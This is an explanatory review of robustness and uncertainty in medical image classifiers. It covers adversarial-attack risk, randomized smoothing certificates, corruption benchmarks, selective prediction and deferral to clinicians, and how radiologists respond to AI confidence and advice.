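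Some people doubt that attackers would bother. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning from many fields. It found that academics had staged some of them, that some would not have achieved a realistic attacker's goal, and that ordinary security measures could largely have prevented others. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites researchers who could not identify any real attacker using the mathematical methods common in research papers. Its subject is network security, so it is only indirect evidence about hospitals. *LatAtk* cites a study that found medical images easier to attack than ordinary photographs, but also found the attacks easy to detect.

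An attacker must also be able to alter the image before it reaches the classifier. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) lists ways this could happen, such as breaking into the image-processing system or intercepting data in transit. *Secure yet fragile* describes compromised hospital computers as an increasingly realistic threat. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on unprotected servers, although someone who can view an image there cannot necessarily change the copy the classifier receives.

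Someone with that much access could swap in another patient's image instead. Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinas and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could detect a swap, whereas an adversarial example keeps the patient's own features. They suggest that scanners store a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) for each new image. This defence takes few resources and works against most tampering, but it would not stop someone from sticking a specially designed patch on the camera lens.

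The risk therefore depends on what the attacker would gain. Fraud is most plausible where a program's answer triggers a payment and the person who supplies the image profits from it. It is less plausible in a screening programme where radiologists read every mammogram and nobody earns more from a false result. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reasonably argues that a clinical model need not withstand the strongest known attack, but that nobody should deploy one untested.

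### Randomized smoothing

Passing such a test is not a guarantee, because a stronger attack may still succeed. Wang and colleagues found that blurring the images largely stopped their noise pattern from working, but a pattern designed with the blurring in mind still succeeded. In *SafeMed-R1*, including altered images in training raised accuracy under attack from about 26% to between 82% and 84%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about three percentage points. *SafeMed-R1* reports this gain only for the attack it tested.

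Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every change up to a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for its most common form. This form makes many copies of the image and adds different random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier labels each copy, and the most frequent label becomes the answer.

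Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer can't change as long as the change to the image is smaller than the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

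The guarantee works because the noise is much larger than the change, so the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily and the votes can shift only slightly. In the worst case, a change of size $r$ lowers the leading label's share of the vote from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a change of size 0.1 could lower a share of 90% to 81%, and it would take a change of size 0.32 to lower it to 50%. The proof makes no assumptions about how the classifier works, so it applies to a network of any size.

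A computer can only estimate the vote shares from a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to find the leading label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for its share, set low enough that each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that labelled every image "normal" would qualify for a certificate of any size.

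### How small the guaranteed changes are

A radius of 0.32 allows a single pixel value to change by 82 grey levels, or 100 values by 8 levels each. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each can change by only about a fifth of a grey level. Brightening the whole image by one level is a change of size 1.52, nearly five times the radius. The guarantee therefore does not cover attacks that change every value by one level. An ordinary difference in exposure is far outside it, as are many of the differences between two photographs of the same patient.

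More noise increases the radius but makes the image harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on everyday photographs from ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius. The last column shows the radius as an equal change to every pixel value.

| Radius | Correct label | Correct and certified | Equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.3 grey levels |
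| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.7 grey levels |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 1.3 grey levels |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 2.0 grey levels |

Medical images are often much larger. Spread evenly over a mammogram with 6 million pixels, a radius of 0.32 allows each pixel to change by only about a thirtieth of a grey level. Xia, Yu and colleagues explain in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) that the largest radius smoothing can certify shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pixel values. Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic, because a high-resolution image stays recognisable under heavier noise, which allows a larger radius. This should help more with a large mass than with specks of calcium that cover only a few pixels.

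Certification is also slow. It took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a 2018 graphics card. At that speed, certifying four mammograms for each of 50,000 women would take one card more than eight months. Classifying a photograph without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program declined to answer for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed the method's main weakness.

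*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of copies is enough, with minimal loss. But using fewer copies limits the radius the program can certify. With $\sigma = 0.25$, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 0.38 from 100 copies and 0.95 from 100,000, and neither radius is large enough to cover brightening the whole image by one grey level.

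### Why a certified label does not protect the decision

Ordinary smoothing counts votes, so a copy labelled "pneumonia" with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that an image may have a large certified radius even though the classifier is unsure about every copy. They average the confidence over the copies instead. If the average confidence in a label is $p$, then after any change no larger than $R$ it is still at least

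$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose a hospital refers patients when the average confidence in "cancer" is at least 0.70. A patient's average is 0.80, with $\sigma = 0.25$. For changes up to $R = 0.1$, the formula guarantees an average of at least $\Phi(0.84 - 0.40) = 0.67$. The label stays "cancer" because 0.67 is above one half, but the average could fall below 0.70, in which case the patient would not be referred.

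The same formula can certify the decision itself. An average probability $p$ can't cross a decision threshold $t$ as long as the change is smaller than

$$R_t = \sigma\left|\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(t)\right|.$$

For this patient, the radius for the referral is 0.08, compared with 0.21 for the label. In the lung infection example, the doctor waits below a probability of 1.3%, treats above 59% and tests in between. With $\sigma = 0.25$, three patients who should all have the test get these radii:

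| Average probability of infection | Radius for the label "no infection" | Radius for the decision to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 45% | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The patient at 1.5% has the least secure decision, even though their label is the most secure. If a manufacturer advertised its average certified radius for labels, a hospital would learn almost nothing about how secure such a patient's decision is.

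Kumar and colleagues obtain larger radii by using the full distribution of confidence values as well as their average. If 100,000 copies of the referred patient's image all gave a confidence of at least 0.75, their method would guarantee an average of at least 0.74 after a change of size 0.1, so the patient would still be referred. They found significantly better certificates with this method on two collections of everyday images. The guarantee limits how far the average can move but doesn't show that it is well calibrated.

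### Certificates for brightness, rotation and blur

A certificate can cover much larger changes if it covers only one kind of change. Suppose the program shifts the brightness of each copy by a random amount, the same for every pixel, with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, and 90% of the copies get the leading label. Cohen and colleagues' proof then covers only uniform changes in brightness, with a radius of 20 × 1.28, or about 26 grey levels. That is more than a hundred times the evenly spread change that the pixel certificate allows, and it is large enough to matter for exposure.

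This works because two changes in brightness add up to one, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. Rotation is harder because software has to estimate new pixel values each time it turns an image. Turning an image by 3° and then by 4° therefore does not give exactly the same image as turning it by 7°, and a certificate must allow for the difference. Blur is also harder, because its strength can't be negative and so can't follow a normal distribution. Methods for such changes include TSS, cited in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), and GSmooth and DeformRS, cited in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024).

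A certificate for brightness changes does not cover blur. A scanner upgrade may change brightness, contrast and sharpness together, so the hospital would need a certificate for the combination. Smoothing still requires many altered copies of each image, and the classifier has to work well on copies that are much too bright or too dark.

### Certified results on medical images

Most work on certificates uses everyday photographs. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) cite two earlier medical applications of smoothing, one for outlining structures in images and one for multimodal models. Their method puts an upper bound on how badly calibrated a classifier can become when someone changes the images slightly, but it does not certify labels. They tested it on 11 medical image collections with a radius of 0.1.

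The method sorts cases into bins by confidence, as in a reliability diagram. The limit for each bin is the sum of three parts: the gap between confidence and accuracy on unaltered images, an allowance for chance due to the small number of cases, and the largest possible change in confidence within the radius. With 100 cases in a bin, the allowance for chance is 14 percentage points.

On familiar data, the limit held in 90% to 99% of bins for the vision transformers tested. On shifted data it held less often, and for a ResNet in only 23% to 57% of bins. The method is fast because it estimates how steeply the confidence changes at the image and assumes that it is no steeper nearby, which may be wrong. The allowance for chance also doesn't cover labels that the change flips. The limits are therefore useful estimates rather than strict certificates, and Fillioux and colleagues describe the work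 as an exploratory first step.

The limits were also loose. For the two smaller transformers, they differed from the actual calibration error on familiar data by an average of 32 to 50 percentage points. A doctor can't use limits this loose to judge whether a patient's risk is above 1.3%.

### Testing realistic damage instead

Corruption tests measure how a model performs on images with the kinds of damage that occur in hospitals. They can include changes far larger than any pixel certificate covers, but they show results only for the examples tested.

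*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with 40 kinds of damage for eight types of medical image. Twelve are general, such as noise, blur and file compression. The other 28 imitate problems of particular machines, such as streaks from metal implants on CT or bubbles in endoscopy. Each has up to five levels of severity, and the highest levels leave images badly degraded.

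Five multimodal models answered questions about the images. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate on clean images, at 67%, but lost 36 percentage points on damaged ones. GPT-4o mini started at 50% and lost about 6 points, so it was more accurate than Gemini on damaged images. MedGemma lost only 3 points. These models are no longer current, but the result shows that accuracy on clean images can be a poor predictor of which model will do best on damaged ones.

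Robustness also depended on the task. Cui and colleagues trained MedGemma to mark the location of a finding by adjusting only a small set of added weights. It succeeded on 65% of clean images and 22% of damaged ones. In separate tests on outlining structures such as tumours, models trained this way lost almost twice as much accuracy as models whose weights had all been retrained. Nine of the 15 most harmful kinds of damage in those tests were specific to medical imaging, so a test designed for everyday photographs would have missed them.

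Patients can cross a decision threshold with little change in average accuracy, for example when a patient's reported risk of lung infection drops from 2% to 1%. A hospital can check for this by compressing, blurring and brightening its own stored images by realistic amounts and counting how many patients cross the threshold.

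## When the classifier should hand the case to a clinician

If some patients' results change when their images are blurred or compressed, a hospital can still use the classifier for the cases it is likely to get right and send the others to a clinician. Researchers call this selective prediction, and they call it an abstention when the classifier gives no answer. Selective prediction helps only if the classifier's uncertainty identifies the cases it would get wrong and the clinician does better on those cases.

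### The risk-coverage curve

The developer ranks cases from most to least certain, usually by confidence, and chooses a cut-off. The program answers the cases above it. Coverage $c$ is the share of cases answered, and risk is the error rate among them:

$$R(c) = \frac{\text{wrong answers at coverage } c}{\text{all answers at coverage } c}.$$

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on the cases the program answers against coverage, the share of all cases it answers. A hospital that will accept at most 5% errors can use the curve to find the highest coverage at which the error rate is no more than 5%. The curve falls as the program answers fewer cases if the ranking is useful, and is flat if the ranking is random.

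Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, report one point on such a curve. Their network decides whether a single slice of a prostate scan shows clinically significant cancer. They run each slice through the network 50 times with Monte Carlo dropout and calculate certainty as $1 - D/0.25$, where $D$ is the variance of the 50 outputs. They set the cut-off at 0.8. They call this score confidence, but it measures only how closely the runs agree, so 50 runs that all put the probability of cancer at 55% would score 1.

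| | Slices | False positives | False negatives | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,861 (80.8%) | 99 | 2 | 5.4% |
| Rejected | 442 (19.2%) | 251 | 126 | 85.3% |
| All | 2,303 | 350 | 128 | 20.8% |

Rejecting a fifth of the slices cut the error rate from 20.8% to 5.4% in the remaining slices. But the classifier was wrong on 85% of the rejected slices, which is strangely high, since guessing between two labels would be wrong about half the time. Ordinary uncertainty doesn't produce that pattern, and Hao and colleagues don't explain it. They also chose the cut-off after repeated experiments and had no independent test group, so the 5.4% needs confirmation on new patients. That figure applies to individual slices, which they did not combine into a diagnosis for each of the 410 patients.

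The paper compares the network's 94.6% accuracy on the slices it accepted with a senior radiologist's 90.8% on all slices, including those the network rejected. It is fairer to compare the radiologist alone, who made 212 errors, with the two working together, where the radiologist reads only the slices the network rejects. The network makes 101 errors on the slices it accepts, so the pair does better only if the radiologist makes fewer than 111 errors on the 442 rejected slices, which means an error rate below about 25%. The paper doesn't report the radiologist's actual error rate on those slices.

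Researchers often condense the curve into the area under it, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. In *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) calculated this area for nine networks that sort cervical cells into five types. Two of the networks each labelled 96.8% of cells correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.01 or less, but the area was 0.005 for one and 0.018 for the other. A random ranking would give about 0.032. Despite its good calibration, the second network's confidence was not much help in finding its errors.

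Averaging the two best networks reduced the area from 0.0028 to 0.0016, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The area also weights all levels of coverage equally, including ones no hospital would choose, such as 10%, so a hospital still needs the error rate at the coverage it plans to use.

### Uncertainty about the label and about the action

A classifier that hands over its least confident cases can choose the wrong patients. In the lung infection example, testing is the best action when the chance of infection is between 1.3% and 59%. A patient with a 45% chance of infection would be labeled "no infection" with only 55% confidence, so the classifier would hand the case to a clinician, although the patient clearly needs the test. At a 1% chance of infection, the classifier would be 99% confident and would keep the case, although a small error in the probability would change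 the best action from not testing to testing.

For this decision, the program should instead hand over patients whose plausible range of probabilities includes a threshold where the action changes. If five retrained networks put a patient's risk between 0.5% and 3%, a clinician should look at the case. A range of 30% to 55% doesn't require review, because the action is the same throughout.

### Abstention on unfamiliar images

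*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that refers an image to a radiologist if five networks disagree on it, or if they agree but the predicted probability of cancer is intermediate. For the remaining images, the rule suggests not doing a biopsy when the probability is low and recommends one when it is high. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues developed the rule on one collection of ultrasound images and applied it to another without adjustment.

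The table shows the results when the disagreement check let through 80% of familiar images and when it let through 50%, the stricter setting that the researchers had designated for the external test.

| | Familiar images, 80% setting | New images, 80% setting | New images, 50% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| Answered | 3,443 of 5,000 | 227 of 614 | 100 of 614 |
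| Wrong answers | 162 (4.7%) | 83 (36.6%) | 22 (22.0%) |

At the same setting, the share of images sent to a radiologist doubled on the new images, but the error rate on the rest still rose almost eightfold. All of these errors were recommendations to biopsy benign nodules. The rule never advised against biopsy for a cancer in the new images, but it gave that advice for only six of those images. On the familiar images, it advised against biopsy for 14 of 3,574 cancers.

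Cancer was less common in the new collection, at 38% of images compared with 71%, which explains part of the rise. That change alone would have made about 17% of the biopsy recommendations wrong at the 80% setting, but 38% were wrong. Abstention therefore did not make up for a classifier that ranked the new images worse and whose thresholds no longer suited them.

A fixed confidence cut-off is no safer. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested open-weight multimodal models on questions about medical images. When they accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong in 12 of 28 combinations of model, question set and confidence method.

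To guarantee a limit on the error rate, a hospital needs local cases with known answers. It must use them to choose a cut-off at which the error rate is below the limit even after allowing for chance. If the hospital fixes a single cut-off in advance, it needs at least 59 accepted answers, all correct, to show with 95% certainty that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Each error raises the number needed. On one collection, Khanmohammadi and colleagues could guarantee a 20% limit while accepting about half the answers from each of the three most accurate models, but they could not guarantee a 5% limit for any useful share of answers.

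### Modelling the clinician's errors

Handing over a case is useful only if the clinician is more likely than the classifier to get it right. Konuk, Welch and colleagues therefore add the clinicians' errors to the risk-coverage curve in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. They used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with assessments from about 14 doctors for each examination.

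The doctors also made more errors on the cases where the network was uncertain. They still did better than the network on its least certain cases, but worse on its most certain ones. Handing the least certain cases to the doctors therefore lowered the combined error rate at first, but handing over too many cases raised it again. For familiar hospitals and machines, the best share to hand over was about 40% with one method of estimating uncertainty and 5% with another.

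Konuk and colleagues' rule uses only the network's uncertainty, while learned deferral also uses records of when clinicians were right or wrong. The best-known example is Google's CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). CoDoC leaves the classifier unchanged and learns from the classifier's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis for each past case.

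Consider scores around 0.6, where an imaginary classifier reports cancer. Handing these cases over changes the result only when the clinician disagrees. Suppose this would lose 5 of every 1,000 cancers, because the clinician misses them, and spare 40 of every 1,000 healthy women a false alarm. If $\lambda$ is the weight on sensitivity and $1-\lambda$ the weight on specificity, CoDoC hands the cases over when

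$$(1-\lambda) \times 0.040 > \lambda \times 0.005.$$

CoDoC would hand these cases to a clinician if the weights were equal, but with $\lambda = 0.9$ it would keep them, because 0.0040 is less than 0.0045. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores because there are few past cases at any one score.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women. Ordinary double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC sent selected cases to double reading and left the rest to the classifier, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, with 66% less work for radiologists. Their main reported result is a 25% reduction in false positives, though these specificities imply a reduction of about 20%.

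For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC reduced false positives with three of five commercial programs. With the other two, no rule based on the program's score could have achieved a significant improvement. All these results come from stored readings, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical.

Later results have been mixed. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, and a system trained to choose which cases to hand to a radiologist did no better. When the system could also choose to show the radiologist the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a radiologist.

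But a version that received only the name of the finding, without the image or the AI's output, also reached 97.5%. The gain therefore seems to come from knowing which reader is best at which finding, and a fixed list could provide that. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists' readings into one, so the result doesn't show how well the system would work with an individual radiologist.

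In 2025, Verboom and colleagues tested a simpler rule for breast screening on 41,469 stored Dutch mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the program decided alone when it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. HealthManagement's *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9% of examinations, and that detection and recall rates were comparable to those of ordinary double reading. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Verboom said "We're not there yet" when asked about sending women home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram.

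### Reporting several labels

A program can report every label that remains plausible instead of abstaining. Split conformal prediction does this with a guarantee. Suppose a hospital has 500 chest X-rays with known diagnoses that were not used in training. For each X-ray, the hospital computes 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label, so the result is close to 1 when that probability was very low. It then sorts the 500 results and takes the 476th smallest, which might be 0.85.

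For a new patient, the program reports every label that scores 0.85 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 15%. The patient in the first section, with probabilities of 67% for pneumonia, 24% for heart failure and 9% for normal, would get "pneumonia or heart failure". The hospital could treat a single label as an answer and send any patient with a longer list to a clinician.

The list is guaranteed to contain the correct label for at least 95% of new patients on average, a share that conformal prediction calls coverage. If a new patient comes from the same population as the 500, the result for their correct label is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 476 is 476/501, just over 95%. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, though a poor classifier produces long lists. The average is taken over possible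 samples of 500 as well as over new patients. For the one sample a hospital has, coverage will usually be between 93% and 97%.

The guarantee doesn't apply to each patient or subgroup. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) warns that coverage can be valid overall while failing systematically on difficult subgroups. Suppose 5% of the patients at a skin clinic have melanoma and the rest have harmless moles. If the lists always contain the correct label for the moles and never for the melanomas, coverage is exactly 95%. The clinic can fix this by setting a separate cut-off for each label, which requires at least 19 known melanomas for 95% coverage. Even then, coverage could be poor for melanomas on dark skin.

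The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) stresses. If a scanner upgrade lowers the probabilities of the correct labels, more than 5% of patients may get a list that omits their diagnosis.

*Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested a conformal method on images of mouth and skin lesions. Coverage was "relatively stable" across groups defined by features such as age, sex and type of lesion. The paper attributes this to the method making no assumptions about how the data are distributed. But that property guarantees only average coverage across all cases, not coverage within each group, so the stability is encouraging evidence about these two collections and may not hold elsewhere.

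A list can also leave out the diagnosis that matters most, because the method doesn't account for harm. With a cut-off of 15%, the list for the chest pain patient in the second section would contain acid reflux, muscle pain and acute coronary syndrome. Aortic dissection, the most dangerous possibility, would be missing because its probability is only 4%.

### When abstention fails

Abstention can't catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. Retrained networks sometimes all give the same wrong label, and in RadLE 2.0 several multimodal models rarely answered "I don't know" even though they were often wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lowers the confidence of answers that resemble past errors, but the method was tested only on everyday images.

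A program may also hand over so many cases that it saves little work. In the thyroid study's external test, a radiologist would still have had to read 84% of the images. In the Dutch mammography study the share was 61.9%, but the time saved may be less than this suggests, since uncertain mammograms probably take longer to read. If they took 50% longer than the average mammogram, total reading time would fall by only 7%.

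A better deferral rule can reduce the number of patients handed to clinicians. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added a measure of uncertainty to a system that learns when to defer, and tested it on diagnosing fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. The share of patients handed over fell from 69% to 36%, with no change in the F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

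Having radiologists read fewer images can also increase the number of women recalled. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a prospective study in which radiologists read only the mammograms that AI had not classed as low-risk, a third of the total. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the recall rate rose by nearly as much. A programme would have to weigh the extra assessments against the reading time saved.

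Handing over only the hardest cases changes the clinician's job. The stored readings in these studies come mostly from doctors who saw the usual mix of easy and hard images. If a program clears the mammograms of two thirds of women, and almost none of those women have cancer, cancer becomes about three times as common among the rest. A radiologist who reads only the remaining mammograms may recall more women or tire faster. Konuk and colleagues note that testing many ways of sharing the work would require prospective data on human decisions or a reliable simulation.

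### Another test or a better model

Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge. If a thyroid nodule looks the same whether it is benign or malignant, neither more training images nor a radiologist looking at the same image can supply the missing information, but a biopsy may settle the diagnosis. If the nodule is of a rare type that the network has hardly seen, an experienced radiologist may recognise it, and a better-trained model could too.

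An ensemble can roughly separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous image from uncertainty caused by the choice of network. Suppose five networks all put the probability of cancer at 60%. The matching results suggest that the image is ambiguous and that a further test may help. For another patient, three networks give 90% and two give 15%. The average is again 60%, but the result depends on which network the hospital uses.

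Sadib and colleagues measure this disagreement with mutual information. If $p_m$ is the probability from network $m$ of $M$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average, it is

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

$H$ is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The first patient's mutual information is zero, and the second's is 0.31.

Disagreement between networks, measured by mutual information, predicted errors less well than confidence did. On the familiar thyroid images, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.045 for mutual information and 0.031 for confidence. One likely reason is that networks can give similar, uncertain predictions for an ambiguous image and still label it wrongly. Confidence is then low, but so is mutual information, so the error is missed. Disagreement was higher on unfamiliar images,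 and a cut-off meant to accept half of the images accepted only 20.5% of those in the new collection.

The separation is only approximate, as Sadib and colleagues acknowledge. Networks trained on the same images may agree that a nodule is malignant even when it is unlike any in those images. The hospital would then order a biopsy for a patient whose nodule an experienced radiologist could have recognised as harmless.

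## How clinicians respond to a displayed confidence

A clinician who takes over a difficult case from a classifier can also be confident and wrong. Diagnostic confidence, the clinician's own certainty about a diagnosis, matters to the patient because a doctor who feels sure is less likely to order another test, ask a colleague or reconsider when a program disagrees.

### How well clinicians judge their own accuracy

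Researchers from the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital asked 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, whether each of 48 bone X-rays of varying difficulty showed a tumour. On the hardest X-rays, only about 37% of the diagnoses were correct, but confidence was still about 80%, according to גואטה's report for the Israeli news site ynet, *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (2026). The study is Bercovich and Ackerman's *Meta-Reasoning processes in radiological decision-making* (2026), published in *Radiology*, according to Ackerman's list of papers at the Technion.

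Random guessing between "tumour" and "normal" would be right half the time, so the hardest X-rays evidently looked like the wrong answer to most participants. The size of the gap depends on which images count as hard, and it is a poor guide to everyday accuracy. But a rule that refers only difficult images to clinicians would give them the cases on which their own confidence is least reliable.

Radiologists' confidence can still indicate how likely they are to be right. In *Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors*, two radiologists judged from MRI scans whether tumours were malignant. They were right in 30 of the 33 readings they felt sure about and in 31 of the other 51. Training may also improve calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. *Measuring and teaching confidence calibration among radiologists* tested doctors on knee scans that might show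 a torn ligament. More experienced radiologists were better calibrated, and residents (doctors training in radiology) improved within two to four weeks of teaching.

### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

The reference site Radiopaedia defines automation bias as a reader's tendency to rely too much on software and disregard their own opinion. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct advice. Calibration does not prevent either mistake. If a perfectly calibrated classifier reports 90% confidence for 100 patients, it will be wrong for about 10 of them. A reader who always agrees with the classifier will repeat its errors, while one who always ignores it will gain nothing from its correct answers.

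In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI. BI-RADS is the standard scale for breast imaging, on which 1 is normal, 3 is "probably benign", and 4 or 5 usually leads to a biopsy. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

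In a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations with AI recommendations, 30% of which the researchers had secretly moved by one category. When the radiologists saw the advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The order made little difference in this study, although Radiopaedia recommends reading the image before looking at the software's findings.

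These rates don't predict how often automation bias occurs in a clinic, where an AI would be wrong much less often. Some of the 65 cases may also be errors the radiologists would have made anyway, since their accuracy without AI was 86.2% on the unaltered examinations. The least experienced readers followed wrong advice more often than the most experienced (41.7% versus 30.0%), but each group had only two people.

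Other radiologists have given an AI's information too little weight compared with their own, according to *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023). In the study, 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the AI's probability for each possible finding, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's probabilities did not. The probabilities improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. The radiologists also treated the AI's information and their own as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

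This second mistake can lead to a wrong decision even when both probabilities are correct. Suppose 5% of patients have the lung infection from the second section. One patient's X-ray shows clear lungs, and from that the doctor and the classifier each estimate a 2% risk. Both estimates rest on the same evidence, so the risk is still 2%. That is above the 1.3% threshold for testing, so the patient should have the test. A doctor who treats the estimates as independent counts the clear lungs twice. The first estimate lowers the odds of infection from 1 in 19 to 1 in 49, and the second lowers them again by the same factor, to about 1 in 126. She arrives at a risk of 0.8% and decides to wait.

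The soft tissue tumour study also suggests that radiologists neglect a displayed score. In the 51 readings where they felt unsure, they were right 61% of the time, and a machine-learning score was right 76% of the time. After seeing the score, they still felt unsure in 49 readings and were right in 63% of them. The score's advantage could be due to chance, but the radiologists seem to have gained little from it when they most needed help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a similar case in which the aid was a diagnosis in words. GPT-4.1 correctly identified a brain tumour from a neuroradiologist's description, but neither of the two readers benefited.

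Explanations can reduce neglect and increase automation bias at the same time. Jiyoung Song and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases with suggestions and written rationales from language models. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept wrong ones (1.71). If a reader would otherwise accept a wrong suggestion 30% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that to 42%. In one case, four of five readers accepted a wrong tumour diagnosis that came with a persuasive rationale. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

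Song and colleagues also found that readers made better use of the advice when the model's confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82). But the confidence levels weren't randomly assigned, and a model may be most confident on cases where its advice is good, so the association doesn't show that displaying the confidence helped.

### When confidence rises more than accuracy

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents in Romania read 112 mammography examinations. Four weeks later, they saw the same images again, along with their own first answers and an AI program's rating of no findings, low, medium or high suspicion. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 single-breast readings and their diagnostic confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, in 19.2%.

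| | First reading | Second reading, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' confidence was 4 or 5 | 70.0% | 81.3% |
| Same category as two experts | 46.6% | 47.6% |
| Rated 4 or 5, among breasts that the experts rated 4 or 5 | 72.0% | 82.3% |
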